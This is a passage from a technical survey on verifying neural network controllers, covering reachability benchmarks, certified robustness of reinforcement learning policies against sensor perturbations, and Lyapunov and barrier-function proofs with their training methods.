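| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | open | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | refuted, 5.6 s | refuted, 1.2 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
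| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | open |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | open |
| Navigation, training on sets | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Cart and pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | open | – |
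| Spacecraft docking | open | – | open |

No two of these tools reached opposite verdicts. They also agreed on VerticalCAS, where they simplified the task by fixing the pilot's choice of acceleration in advance. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the aircraft, which is already descending. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the aircraft stays clear of the intruder at the two slower descent rates and violates the requirement at the two faster ones. If the pilot always picks the worst acceleration, which only CORA and CROWN-Reach tested, the aircraft stays clear only at the slowest rate. The violations are also violations in the original task, because it allows the pilot to make those choices. The proofs are weaker evidence that the aircraft is safe in the original task, because a real pilot could mix accelerations in ways that neither fixed choice covers.

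Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on how often it updates. Three tools proved that the single pendulum's controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, immrax found a run that misses the safe range. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed-loop systems.

The navigation benchmark compares two neural network controllers that drive around an obstacle. One was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states, an approach related to certified training. CORA took 412 seconds to analyze the first network and 2.3 seconds to analyze the second. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

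The controllers have no more than a thousand neurons, which is tiny by the standards of VNN-COMP, yet some loops remain unverified. The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds over 10 seconds, so a proof has to enclose the system's possible states through 500 decisions. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each dimension. In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this nonlinear rule. But CORA's enclosure also grew very large over time while simulated runs stayed stable. The verdicts barely changed from 2025. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

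All of these proofs cover a run only up to a fixed time. A guarantee with no time limit needs a different kind of proof, usually one based on a Lyapunov function.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Computing reachable sets requires a model of the plant, but reinforcement learning often has only a simulator. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees on the policy's actions or its total reward.

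Many policies use a Q-network to estimate the future reward of each available action in a given state, then pick the action with the highest estimate. CARRL, the method presented in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), assumes that the true state lies in a box around the observation. It uses linear relaxation to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the box, then picks the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 9 at the observed state and a lower bound of 2 over the box, while another has an estimate of 7 and a lower bound of 5. CARRL picks the second action, whereas an ordinary policy picks the first.

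Everett and colleagues note that a controller has to act even when its decision is sensitive to perturbation, and that some wrong actions are much worse than others. A verifier for classifiers would only report the sensitivity. The researchers tested CARRL on simulated pedestrian avoidance, pole balancing and the video game Pong, and found that it made policies more robust to noise and attacks.

CARRL's guarantee concerns the network's estimate of future reward, though, and Kumar and colleagues object that this estimate may be wrong. A Q-network that assigns too high a value to a dangerous action everywhere in the box will also give it a high lower bound. The Q-value carries information about the future, but CARRL doesn't check that information against the plant.

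### Bounding the reward of a run

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified the reward itself. They began with single decisions, averaging the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation. The certified radius has the same form as in randomised smoothing. If q₁ and q₂ are the smoothed values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change within

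r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

For a whole run of H steps, they treated all the observations as one long input. An error of size ε at every step has a total Euclidean length of ε√H. If p is a chosen percentile, the p-th percentile of the reward under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

With 100 steps and errors a tenth as large as the noise, ε√H/σ is 1. The median reward under attack is then guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of reward in unattacked runs. A similar bound on the average reward is much looser because it subtracts about 80% of the range of possible rewards in this case.

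For deterministic environments, CROP also includes a search that follows individual runs. At each state, the search finds every action that an attacker with errors up to ε could cause and starts a new branch for each. The lowest total reward at the end of any branch is a lower bound on the smoothed policy's total reward. Because the tree contains every action the attacker could cause, the bound holds whatever strategy the attacker uses. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so the search limits this growth by pruning branches and storing states it has already explored.

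Wu, Li and colleagues applied these methods to policies from nine training algorithms. On Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the search often gave a bound equal to the reward measured under a PGD attack, so no better bound was possible in those cases. On Pong, the search gave a bound above zero only for small errors and little noise. The policies' certified radii rose and fell periodically over each Pong run, which fits a game where the paddle's movement matters much more when the ball is close.

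### An attacker who adapts

The proof behind ordinary smoothing compares two noise distributions, one around the true input and one around the attacker's. It requires them to differ only by a shift, which can fail over several steps. Kumar and colleagues give a two-step example. The policy adds noise to its first observation and acts on the result. The attacker learns something about that noise from the action and uses it to choose the second error. Because the second error now depends on the first step's noise, the distributions over the whole sequence differ by more than a shift, and the standard proof does not apply.

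They proved that a guarantee of the same form holds anyway. Suppose the policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation, and achieves some outcome, such as a reward above a threshold, with probability p when nobody attacks. Let B limit the attacker's total budget, measured as the Euclidean length of all the errors together. Then the probability of that outcome under attack is at least

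Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With B = σ, a 99% chance of success cannot fall below 91%, and a 90% chance cannot fall below 61%.

The proof simplifies the attacker step by step. An attacker who makes random choices is no stronger than one who always makes the most damaging of those choices, so the proof can ignore the attacker's randomness. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so in the worst case only the size of an error matters. The proof can therefore shift the budget from later steps to earlier ones, until all of it is on one coordinate of the first observation. This reduces the problem to the original comparison of two shifted clouds. No better bound is possible without assumptions about the environment, because a simple one-step game attains this one exactly.

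Applying the theorem to every possible reward threshold gives a lower bound on the average reward. Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill, Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. They estimated the probabilities without an attack from 10,000 runs per task. On the pole and Pong tasks, the smoothed policy's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under attack. Attacks on the smoothed policies never brought the reward close to the guaranteed minimum, which could mean that the bound is loose or that the attacks were weak.

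Policy smoothing is also quick enough for a fast controller, because it runs the network once per decision, on one noisy observation, and does all the sampling before deployment. At the speeds reported for one-goal Pong, 10,000 runs take a little over an hour.

The method works poorly on long runs. In full games of Pong, which last until one player scores 21 goals, its certificates became useless. The theorem must hold even in environments where one early error ruins all later rewards, although each round of Pong is nearly independent of the last. The same problem would affect a controller that acts 100 times a second for a minute. If the sensor can be wrong by ε at each of the 6,000 steps, B is about 77ε. A 99% chance of success then stays above one half only if ε is below 0.03σ, so the noise must be over 30 times larger than the errors it protects against.

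In the loop with u = −0.7x, each step halves the effect of old errors, so the state settles within 1.4ε of the target however long the run lasts. Policy smoothing assumes nothing about the plant, so it applies widely but cannot make use of this stability.

### Less variable rewards and miscalibrated sensors

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept the adaptive attacker but changed how the bound is computed. Its method, ReCePS, replaces the set of effects the attacker could have on the distribution of runs with a larger set that is easier to optimise over. It gives bounds for several ways of measuring the errors. The gap between its bound and policy smoothing's shrank as the noise increased.

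Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended ReCePS to policies for which an unreliable reward is worse than a steady one. Their measure of a random reward R is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

with β negative. For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. A steady reward of 10 scores 10, while an even chance of 0 or 20 scores 5.7 at β = −0.1, although its average is also 10.

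Training with this measure generally raised the certified bounds, especially against larger attacks, even when the certificate was for the plain average. This may be because an attacker can do less damage to a policy with steady returns. If a policy earns 20 half the time and 0 otherwise, the policy smoothing formula with B = σ shows that an attacker could cut the chance of earning 20 from 50% to 16%, which lowers the average from 10 to 3.2. A policy that always earns 10 has no bad runs for the attacker to make more likely. Beyond a certain level of risk aversion, however, the policies became so cautious that their certified bounds fell again.

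*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) addresses the inverse problem of finding how far a sensor's true behaviour can depart from the model before a given policy's loss in value exceeds an acceptable limit. This analysis suits a sensor whose error rates differ from its data sheet better than it suits a deliberate attack. Engineers can use the result to decide how accurate the sensor has to be. For the loop with u = −0.7x, keeping the state within 0.2 of the target in the long run requires a sensor accurate to about 0.14.

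## Lyapunov functions and the certified region of attraction

The reachable-set proofs in ARCH-COMP cover only a limited time, but a Lyapunov function can prove stability without a time limit. It assigns a number to each state. If that number falls by a fixed fraction at every step from every state in a region that the loop never leaves, the loop must settle at the equilibrium. The verifier therefore only has to check one step from each state in the region.

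### The conditions and a short proof

Let g be the closed-loop map, so that x⁺ = g(x), and let x* be its equilibrium. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, look for a function V and a bounded set S around x* such that

- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S,
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every state in S, for some fixed κ greater than 0.

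The loop must also never leave S. The decrease condition then applies at every step, and after t steps

V(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀),

which shrinks to zero. It remains to show that the state itself goes to x*. Pick any distance r. If V is continuous, and positive everywhere except at x* in a closed box containing S, then its values at states in the box at least r from x* have a minimum m above zero. Once V(x_t) drops below m, the state must be within r of x*, and it stays there because V never rises again. This works for every r, so the state converges. A run that starts close enough to x* has V below m from the outset and never strays farther than r, which is the other half of asymptotic stability.

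For the running example with the clipped controller, V = |x| works as a Lyapunov function. For |x| up to 1.43, the loop halves the state and therefore V. For larger positive x, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which multiplies V by 1.2 − 1/x. This factor is 0.95 at x = 4, about 0.996 at x = 4.9, and 1 at x = 5. The decrease condition therefore holds on |x| ≤ 4 with κ = 0.05, and on |x| ≤ 4.9 with κ = 0.004. No single κ works for all |x| < 5, but every state in that range belongs to a smaller set on which some positive κ works, so the argument covers the whole region of attraction.

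κ also gives a lower bound on the convergence speed, though often a pessimistic one. With κ = 0.05, a run from x = 4 is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the target after 72 steps, but the real loop gets there in 11.

Designers can build the positivity condition into V. Yang and colleagues use either a quadratic function or |φ(x) − φ(x*)| plus a weighted distance from x*, where φ is a neural network. Both functions are zero at x* and positive elsewhere regardless of the trained weights, so the verifier only has to check the decrease condition.

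A plant that follows a differential equation has no next step. If f(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the controller, the decrease condition becomes

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x).

The left side is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, so the inequality makes V decay at least as fast as e^(−κt). This form requires V to be differentiable, and Li and colleagues note that this makes it harder to build positivity into a neural network.

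### When V falls but the state escapes

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check a condition over a box B, and a box is rarely invariant. In the earlier wall example, the loop is x⁺ = −0.8x. If B runs from the wall at −0.3 to 0.5, V = |x| falls by 20% in one step from every state in B. But the state 0.5 moves to −0.4, which is past the wall and outside B, where the verifier has not checked the condition.

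The usual remedy is a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some number ρ. If V starts below ρ and falls at each step, it stays below ρ. Chang and colleagues (2019) and Dai and colleagues (2021) first verified that V decreases over the whole box, then set ρ to the smallest value of V on the box's edge, which gives the largest sublevel set that fits inside. In the example, that set is |x| < 0.3.

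Yang and colleagues point out that this procedure requires V to fall even at states outside the sublevel set, for which it guarantees nothing. In the running example with the clipped controller, a box from −6 to 6 fails because V rises at every state beyond 5. The procedure also lets the sublevel set grow only until it touches the edge of the box, even if the loop would stay inside the box from a larger set. The resulting set may also not be invariant, because in discrete time the state moves in jumps and can land outside the box at a point where V is small again.

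### One condition for every state in the box

Yang and colleagues certify the set S of all states in B with V(x) < ρ, where S may run up against the edge of the box. Every state x in B has to satisfy

[ V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B ] or V(x) ≥ ρ.

A state in S does not satisfy the part after "or", so it must satisfy the part in brackets. The next state is therefore in B with V below ρ, which puts it in S again. So S is invariant, V shrinks by the factor 1 − κ at every step, and the proof above applies. States with V(x) ≥ ρ satisfy the condition automatically, and the certificate does not cover them.

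In the box from −0.3 to 0.5, this condition holds with ρ = 0.375. Every state from −0.3 to 0.375 moves to a state between −0.3 and 0.24, so the certified set extends a quarter farther on the positive side than the older method allows. The condition also holds for the clipped controller in the box from −6 to 6, with ρ = 4 and κ = 0.05. Every state in that box either lies within 4 of the target and moves closer, or is exempt from the condition.

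Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The plant is x⁺ = x + 0.1u, where x and u each have two components, and the controller is u = −x, so each step multiplies the state by 0.9. They take V(x) = x₁² + x₂², κ = 0.1 and the square in which both components lie between −1 and 1. Each step reduces V to 81% of its previous value, below the required maximum of 90%, and no state leaves the square.

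The older method can certify only the disc x₁² + x₂² < 1, because V equals 1 at the middle of each side of the square. The new condition holds for any ρ, and with ρ above 2, the value of V at the corners, it certifies the whole square. The disc covers 79% of the square's area. The gap widens quickly in higher dimensions. The corresponding ball fills only 8% of the cube with six state variables and 1.6% with eight.

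To find the largest ρ that can be verified for a given V, the program starts from an estimate and uses the verifier to check whether the condition holds. It raises or lowers ρ by a fixed factor until it has one value that passes and one that fails, then bisects between them.

The new condition mattered most for a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, which Yang and colleagues modelled in a vertical plane with six state variables. When they required V to decrease over the whole box, projected gradient descent found violations throughout training, so they never had a candidate worth verifying. The box probably contained states from which that controller could not recover.

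### Four ways to check the inequality

**Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers** search for a state that violates the Lyapunov condition and return either a candidate counterexample or a proof that none exists. In 2019, Chang and colleagues used the SMT solver dReal, which accepts sines, products and smooth network units but processes the problem as one large formula. In a neural control problem, that formula nests the controller inside the plant and the plant inside V. According to Yang and colleagues, the controllers certified this way are simple because such formulas are hard to handle.

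**Mixed-integer programming**, which Dai and colleagues used in 2021, gives each ReLU unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. These constraints are linear, so a standard solver can search for the worst violation. The plant has to be piecewise linear as well. If it contains a sine, the engineer must replace the sine with a piecewise linear approximation, and the proof then applies only to the approximate plant unless the engineer also accounts for the approximation error.

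**Sum-of-squares programming** applies when the plant, the controller and V are all polynomials. It proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For the loop x⁺ = 0.5x with V = x² and κ = 0.1, the expression is 0.9x² − 0.25x² = 0.65x², which is the square of √0.65·x. A semidefinite program can find such sums. The method cannot directly handle a ReLU network, or a lidar sensor whose readings stop at 5 metres, like the one Yang and colleagues put on one of their quadrotors. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, add that these programs are numerically sensitive and become infeasible for large systems or high-degree polynomials.

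**Bound propagation with branch and bound** treats V, the controller and the plant as a single function, sines included, and bounds it over pieces of the box. Because the condition is an "or", the verifier can discard a piece as soon as it proves one of the alternatives there, so pieces far outside the sublevel set need only a rough lower bound on V.

Yang and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with the mixed-integer verifier from DITL, an earlier method, on networks trained with DITL. For a pendulum with two state variables, α,β-CROWN was slower, at 11.3 seconds against 7.8, mostly because of its startup time. It was faster on the two larger systems, taking 129 seconds against 448 for a cart and pole with four state variables, and 217 seconds against 1,935 for a simplified aircraft with six. In the aircraft test, an error in DITL's code caused both verifiers to check a smaller region than intended.

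The times for the networks that Yang and colleagues trained themselves were:

| System | What the controller receives | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

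A controller that receives only part of the state needs a second network, called an observer, to estimate the rest. The proof must cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The controllers are tiny, with two to four layers of eight units. The amount of computation seems to depend mainly on the number of variables, since each one adds a dimension along which the verifier can split the box.

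The case for bound propagation is less settled for small problems. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, chose mixed-integer programming for safety proofs with two to six state variables. They argued that verifiers designed for image classifiers do worse than the basic method on such small networks. They also reported that verifying a fairly small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours.

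Accounts differ on how large a system SMT solvers have handled. Yang, Hu and colleagues credit Chang's group with a verified Lyapunov function for a humanoid with six state variables, but Yang, Dai and colleagues say the method struggled beyond two state variables and mention errors and trouble reproducing the results.

Results from VNN-COMP 2026 favour bound propagation. One benchmark asks for Lyapunov proofs for a quadrotor with six state variables, with time limits that average about half a minute. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other program proved any. The benchmark is easier than the 1.1-hour proof in one respect, because a small ReLU network imitating the quadrotor replaces its equations of motion, so a proof applies to the imitation. The methods also now overlap, since α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer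 programming on some smaller networks.

### The trouble at the equilibrium

V(x*) and V(g(x*)) are both zero, so the decrease condition holds with equality at x*. Even a slightly loose bound will fail to verify it there.

For the loop x⁺ = 0.5x with V = |x| and κ = 0.1, the verifier has to show that 0.9|x| − |0.5x| is never negative. On a piece from −w to w, the best straight line below 0.9|x| is 0, and the best line above |0.5x| is 0.5w. The computed lower bound on the difference is therefore −0.5w, although the true minimum is 0. Splitting the piece makes w smaller, but the bound stays negative on any piece with zero in its interior.

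A cut exactly at zero solves this case because |x| is linear on each side, so the bounds are exact and the expression becomes 0.4|x|. Yang, Dai and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's rule for choosing cuts so that it favours cuts at the equilibrium.

If V is curved, this cut is not enough. With V = x², the verifier must prove that 0.9x² − 0.25x² is never negative. On the piece from 0 to w, the best lower bound from straight lines is about −0.017w². The bound approaches zero rapidly as w shrinks, but it stays negative.

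One option is to allow a small tolerance. Li and colleagues accept a violation of up to 10⁻⁶ in their example code, so V(g(x)) can be as large as (1 − κ)V(x) + 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.1, this guarantees only that V settles below 10⁻⁵, so for V = x² the state ends up within about 0.003 of the target. An engineer may not care about an error that small, but the result doesn't prove asymptotic stability.

Another way is to leave out a small region around the equilibrium. For continuous-time loops, Li and colleagues check the decrease only where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. They also check that the state isn't moving outward where this region meets the edge of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V at most c₂ then enters the small set where V is at most c₁. It stays there because it is continuous and would have to pass through the region where V decreases to leave. A discrete-time trajectory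 could jump over that region, so the small set needs a separate check.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos keep full asymptotic stability by proving the core by hand. Close to the equilibrium, a smooth plant behaves almost like a linear one. They choose the quadratic part of V to suit that linear plant, which gives

rate of change of V = −α‖x‖² + ρ(x),

where α is positive and the remainder ρ(x) shrinks faster than ‖x‖² near zero. Bounds on the curvature of the plant and the network give a radius within which the first term must win. dReal then has to check only the states outside that radius. In both of their two-variable examples, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos set the excluded radius to 10⁻⁴. They don't report the radius that their formula gives, which must be at least as large for the two halves of the proof to meet.

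### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves that the state reaches a target, while a barrier function proves only that the state never leaves a set. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) traces barrier certificates to Prajna (2006) and notes that computing them by convex optimisation can give numerically sensitive and unsound results.

In the form that Li and colleagues use, the safe set consists of all states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. In continuous time, the barrier condition is

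∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x) for every state in the safe set,

with α positive. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. The closer the state comes to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Nothing requires the state to approach any particular point.

With the three-action controller from the running example, the loop is not asymptotically stable at zero, so no Lyapunov function can prove convergence there. But h(x) = 0.6 − |x| proves that a state starting in |x| ≤ 0.6 never leaves that set. If |x| ≤ 0.5, the next state is at most 0.6 from zero, and if 0.5 < |x| ≤ 0.6, it is less than 0.4 from zero.

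A Lyapunov function can also prove safety if its certified set contains no dangerous states. But the Lyapunov conditions are stronger than safety requires, which may shrink the certified set.

A designer can also use the condition before choosing a controller. A control barrier function requires only that, at each state, some permitted action satisfies the inequality. If the plant's rate of change is linear in the action and the permitted actions form a shape with flat sides, the designer needs to test only the corners of that shape.

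The cersyve benchmark, which Yang, Hu and colleagues created, contains proofs of this kind. Each task has a controller and a constraint, such as keeping a positive distance from obstacles. A neural network approximates a value function, the largest violation of the constraint that the run will ever reach. States where the network's output is zero or less form the claimed safe set, and the verifier must prove two things about them:

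- every state in the set satisfies the constraint now;
- from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

Together, these two conditions ensure that the constraint holds forever. An approximation error in the network can break either one. On a simple task with two state variables, the network's safe set was initially larger than the true one and included states from which a violation was unavoidable. Further training on counterexamples corrected this error.

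VNN-COMP 2026 used 12 cersyve problems, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Three other programs found all six counterexamples but no proofs.

### When the proof fails

The loop may be stable even if the proof fails. The verifier may have run out of time before its bounds were tight enough. Even a genuine counterexample refutes only the combination of V, κ and ρ that the engineer proposed.

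The required speed may be too high. With V = |x| and κ = 0.1, the running example fails at x = 4 because the first step reduces the state by only 5%, even though the state still converges.

V may also have the wrong shape. Consider a loop with two state variables:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

The state (0, 1) is a counterexample to V = x₁² + x₂², since it moves to (2, 0.5) and V rises from 1 to 4.25. The loop still converges from every state, because x₂ halves at each step and x₁ also decays once x₂ is small. V = x₁² + 16x₂² proves this, though a search restricted to functions with circular level sets would miss it. This V falls from 16 to 8 on the step from (0, 1), and by at least a quarter from every state.

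Trajectories that start outside a certified region may also converge. In simulations by Yang, Dai and colleagues, the lidar quadrotor reached the desired height from most states in the box, including many outside the certified set.

Showing that a loop fails to converge requires evidence about the loop itself. In the running example, x = 5 is a second equilibrium, so a run that starts there never reaches zero, and no choice of V could certify that state.

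## Training a controller together with its Lyapunov function

An engineer who trains a controller for performance alone has to find V afterwards, and a valid V may not exist. Suppose training in the running example produces u = −0.7x + 0.01 instead of u = −0.7x. The loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.01, which converges to 0.02 instead of zero, so no Lyapunov function can prove convergence to zero, even though the average error hardly changes.

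Published controllers have had this fault. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, tested the released networks of an earlier method. One of them, which pushes a mass along a line, should output 0 at the target but output 0.37. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the stability guarantee was empty. Yang and colleagues prevent this through the controller's structure. They use

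u(x) = h(x) − h(x*) + u*, clipped to the permitted range,

where h is a neural network and u* is the action that holds the plant at x*. The controller outputs u* at x* whatever its weights are.

Even when a loop converges, the V that proves it may have a complicated shape, and the controller's weights may make every bound loose. Researchers therefore usually train the controller and V together so that each can adapt to the other.

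### Collecting counterexamples

Joint training needs a number that measures how badly a state violates the Lyapunov condition. For a box B and a claimed set of states with V(x) < ρ, one such measure is

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + d(x⁺) },

where d(x⁺) is how far the next state lies outside B. It is positive only if x belongs to the claimed set and either V falls too slowly or the next state leaves the box. If g is at most zero everywhere in B, the condition from the previous section holds.

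Counterexample-guided training repeats a cycle:

1. Search B for states where g is positive.
2. Add them to the training data.
3. Adjust the weights of the controller and V to lower g on all the states collected so far.
4. Return to step 1, until the search finds nothing more. Then run a verifier over the whole box.

In the running example with the clipped controller, take V = |x|, κ = 0.05 and the claim that the certified set is |x| < 4.5. The condition fails for |x| between 4 and 4.5, and g is largest at 4.4, where it equals 0.1. The controller already pushes as hard as it can there, so only a change in V can help. Let

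V = |x| + c·ReLU(|x| − 3),

which is steeper beyond 3, and set ρ to the value of V at 4.5. Raising c from 0 to 2 repairs the condition at 4.4, but states between 4.4 and 4.5 still violate it, so the next search adds one of those. At c = 5, no violations remain, and V proves convergence from every state with |x| < 4.5.

This is adversarial training with the Lyapunov condition as the loss:

min over θ of [ max over x in B of g(x) ],

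where θ contains the weights of both the controller and V. For an image classifier, the inner search covers small changes to one image, and the correct label has to come from the data. Here it covers the whole box, and the plant's equations take the place of the label because they determine x⁺. That removes a danger described earlier, in which adversarial training lowered a controller's gain until it could no longer stabilise the plant. With V = |x|, a gain below 0.2 would make V rise near the target, and the loss would register it.

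### Cheap searches and candidate states

Earlier methods ran an SMT or mixed-integer solver in every training cycle to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with PGD, run on large batches of states, and called the verifier only after training. Five of the systems they trained this way passed verification. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) reran the released code for *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, and training took between 7 and 13 minutes per system. Verifying the six-variable quadrotor took 1.1 hours, so calling the verifier in every cycle would have been impractical.

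A missed counterexample does little harm during training because the verifier will find it at the end, but the final check can then fail. Li and colleagues repeated the training of Yang and colleagues five times on each of several systems, and three to five runs succeeded on each system.

The loss also has a useless solution. If V exceeds ρ almost everywhere, the claimed set shrinks to nearly nothing and g is almost never positive. Yang and colleagues therefore choose candidate states that they want the certified set to contain, and add the penalty

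Σ ReLU(V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1),

which is zero once V is below ρ at every candidate xᵢ. In the running example, candidates at 4.5 and −4.5 would push the set outward on both sides.

The candidates have to be chosen with some care, because the set grows in only one direction if they all lie that way, and irregularly scattered candidates pull its shape in conflicting directions. Yang and colleagues start from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for a linear approximation of the plant. They first pick candidates at which the LQR's Lyapunov function has the same value, and later pick states slightly outside the current region. They also begin with a small box and enlarge it during training. A penalty on large weights lowers the networks' Lipschitz constants, which makes the final proof easier.

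### Training on bounds instead of points

PGD can eliminate every violation it finds and still leave a network that is slow to verify, because the verifier works with bounds and the training never used them. Shi and colleagues apply certified training to the problem. Certified training of an image classifier only has to bound the loss over a small box around each image. A stability proof has to cover all of B, and a single bound over B would be far too loose to train on. Their method, CT-BaB, therefore carries out branch and bound during training:

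1. Cut B into a grid of smaller boxes, about as many as fit in one training batch.
2. For each box, use linear relaxation to compute an upper bound on g.
3. Adjust the weights to push these bounds below zero by a small margin. A second term, with a weight of only 0.0001, does the same for the worst state that PGD finds in each box.
4. After each pass through the data, cut every box whose bound is still positive into two. Try each dimension in turn and keep the cut that gives the lowest loss.
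5. After training, give the boxes to α,β-CROWN as its starting point and let it split further until it has proved the condition on all of them.

The proof depends only on the last step, so poor choices in the first four can make verification slow or unsuccessful but not unsound. To keep the certified set from shrinking too much, CT-BaB draws random states from B and adds a penalty when too few of them have V below ρ. Random sampling replaces the hand-picked candidates and needs no LQR solution.

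The largest test was the quadrotor with a lidar sensor, whose proof involves eight variables. Training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with about 20 million, of which 94% needed no further splitting. Compared with the method of Yang and colleagues, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the volume of the certified region rose by a factor of 164, from 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. In eight dimensions, that makes the region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It still fills only about 1/900 of the whole box, up from 1/150,000. The two tasks may differ slightly, because Shi and colleagues describe a sensor with four lidar rays and Yang and colleagues describe one with six.

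Most of the time saved comes from step 5. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours. Training took 2 hours on bounds, compared with 7.5 minutes on points, but the total time still fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. For the quadrotor whose controller receives the full state, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds. The total rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51, but the certified region was 16 times as large.

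### Learning where the region of attraction ends

The methods described so far work inside a box that the engineer fixes in advance, and the certified region can't extend past it. Li and colleagues instead try to learn the region of attraction itself, with a two-stage method that uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov.

The idea is to add up how far the state is from the target over a whole run. In the running example with the clipped controller, the distances add up to about 25 for a run that starts at 4, 84 from 4.9 and 146 from 4.99. From 5 or beyond, the sum is infinite. Let S(x) be this sum for a run starting at x, and squash it into the range from 0 to 1:

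W(x) = tanh(0.01·S(x)).

W is about 0.24 at 4, 0.68 at 4.9 and 0.90 at 4.99, and it is exactly 1 wherever the loop fails to converge. The states with W below 1 therefore form the whole region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function may prove convergence for only part of that region.

For a plant that follows a differential equation, an integral replaces the sum. If f(x) is the rate at which the state changes, W satisfies a form of Zubov's equation,

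∇W(x)·f(x) = −a(1 + W(x))(1 − W(x))‖x‖ᵖ,

for positive constants a and p, with W equal to 0 at the target and approaching 1 at the edge of the region. The right side is negative everywhere in the region except at the target, so W is also a Lyapunov function.

The first stage trains the controller together with a network that approximates W. One part of the loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation. Another compares the network's output with the integral. Computing the integral would normally require simulating each run until it converges, but Li and colleagues simulate only a short stretch and add the network's value at the end of it as an estimate of the rest. In the running example, this would mean computing S(4) as 4 + S(3.8).

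Half of the training states come from inside the estimated region and half from where W is close to 1. Random sampling from the training box would rarely land inside the region. For a cart balancing a pole, the final estimated region filled less than 1% of the box. The box starts small. At intervals, the program simulates runs from inside the current estimate and expands the box to include every state that the converging runs pass through.

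The second stage is counterexample-guided training with PGD, as before. Both stages were necessary on the cart and pole. With the first stage alone, every simulated run converged, but PGD still found violations. Some simulated runs did not converge when the first stage was skipped or used random sampling. Counterexample-guided training seems to need a controller that already nearly works, which other methods get from an LQR.

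For the pendulum with a strong motor, the two-stage method certified a region with an average area of 2,947, compared with 505 for CT-BaB. This comparison favours the two-stage method, because CT-BaB worked in a box with an area of only 576. For the cart and pole, the two-stage method certified 306, about 330 times what CT-BaB certified in the only one of five runs by Li and colleagues that succeeded. The two-stage results are also for controllers that act continuously, while the CT-BaB results are for controllers that act at fixed intervals.

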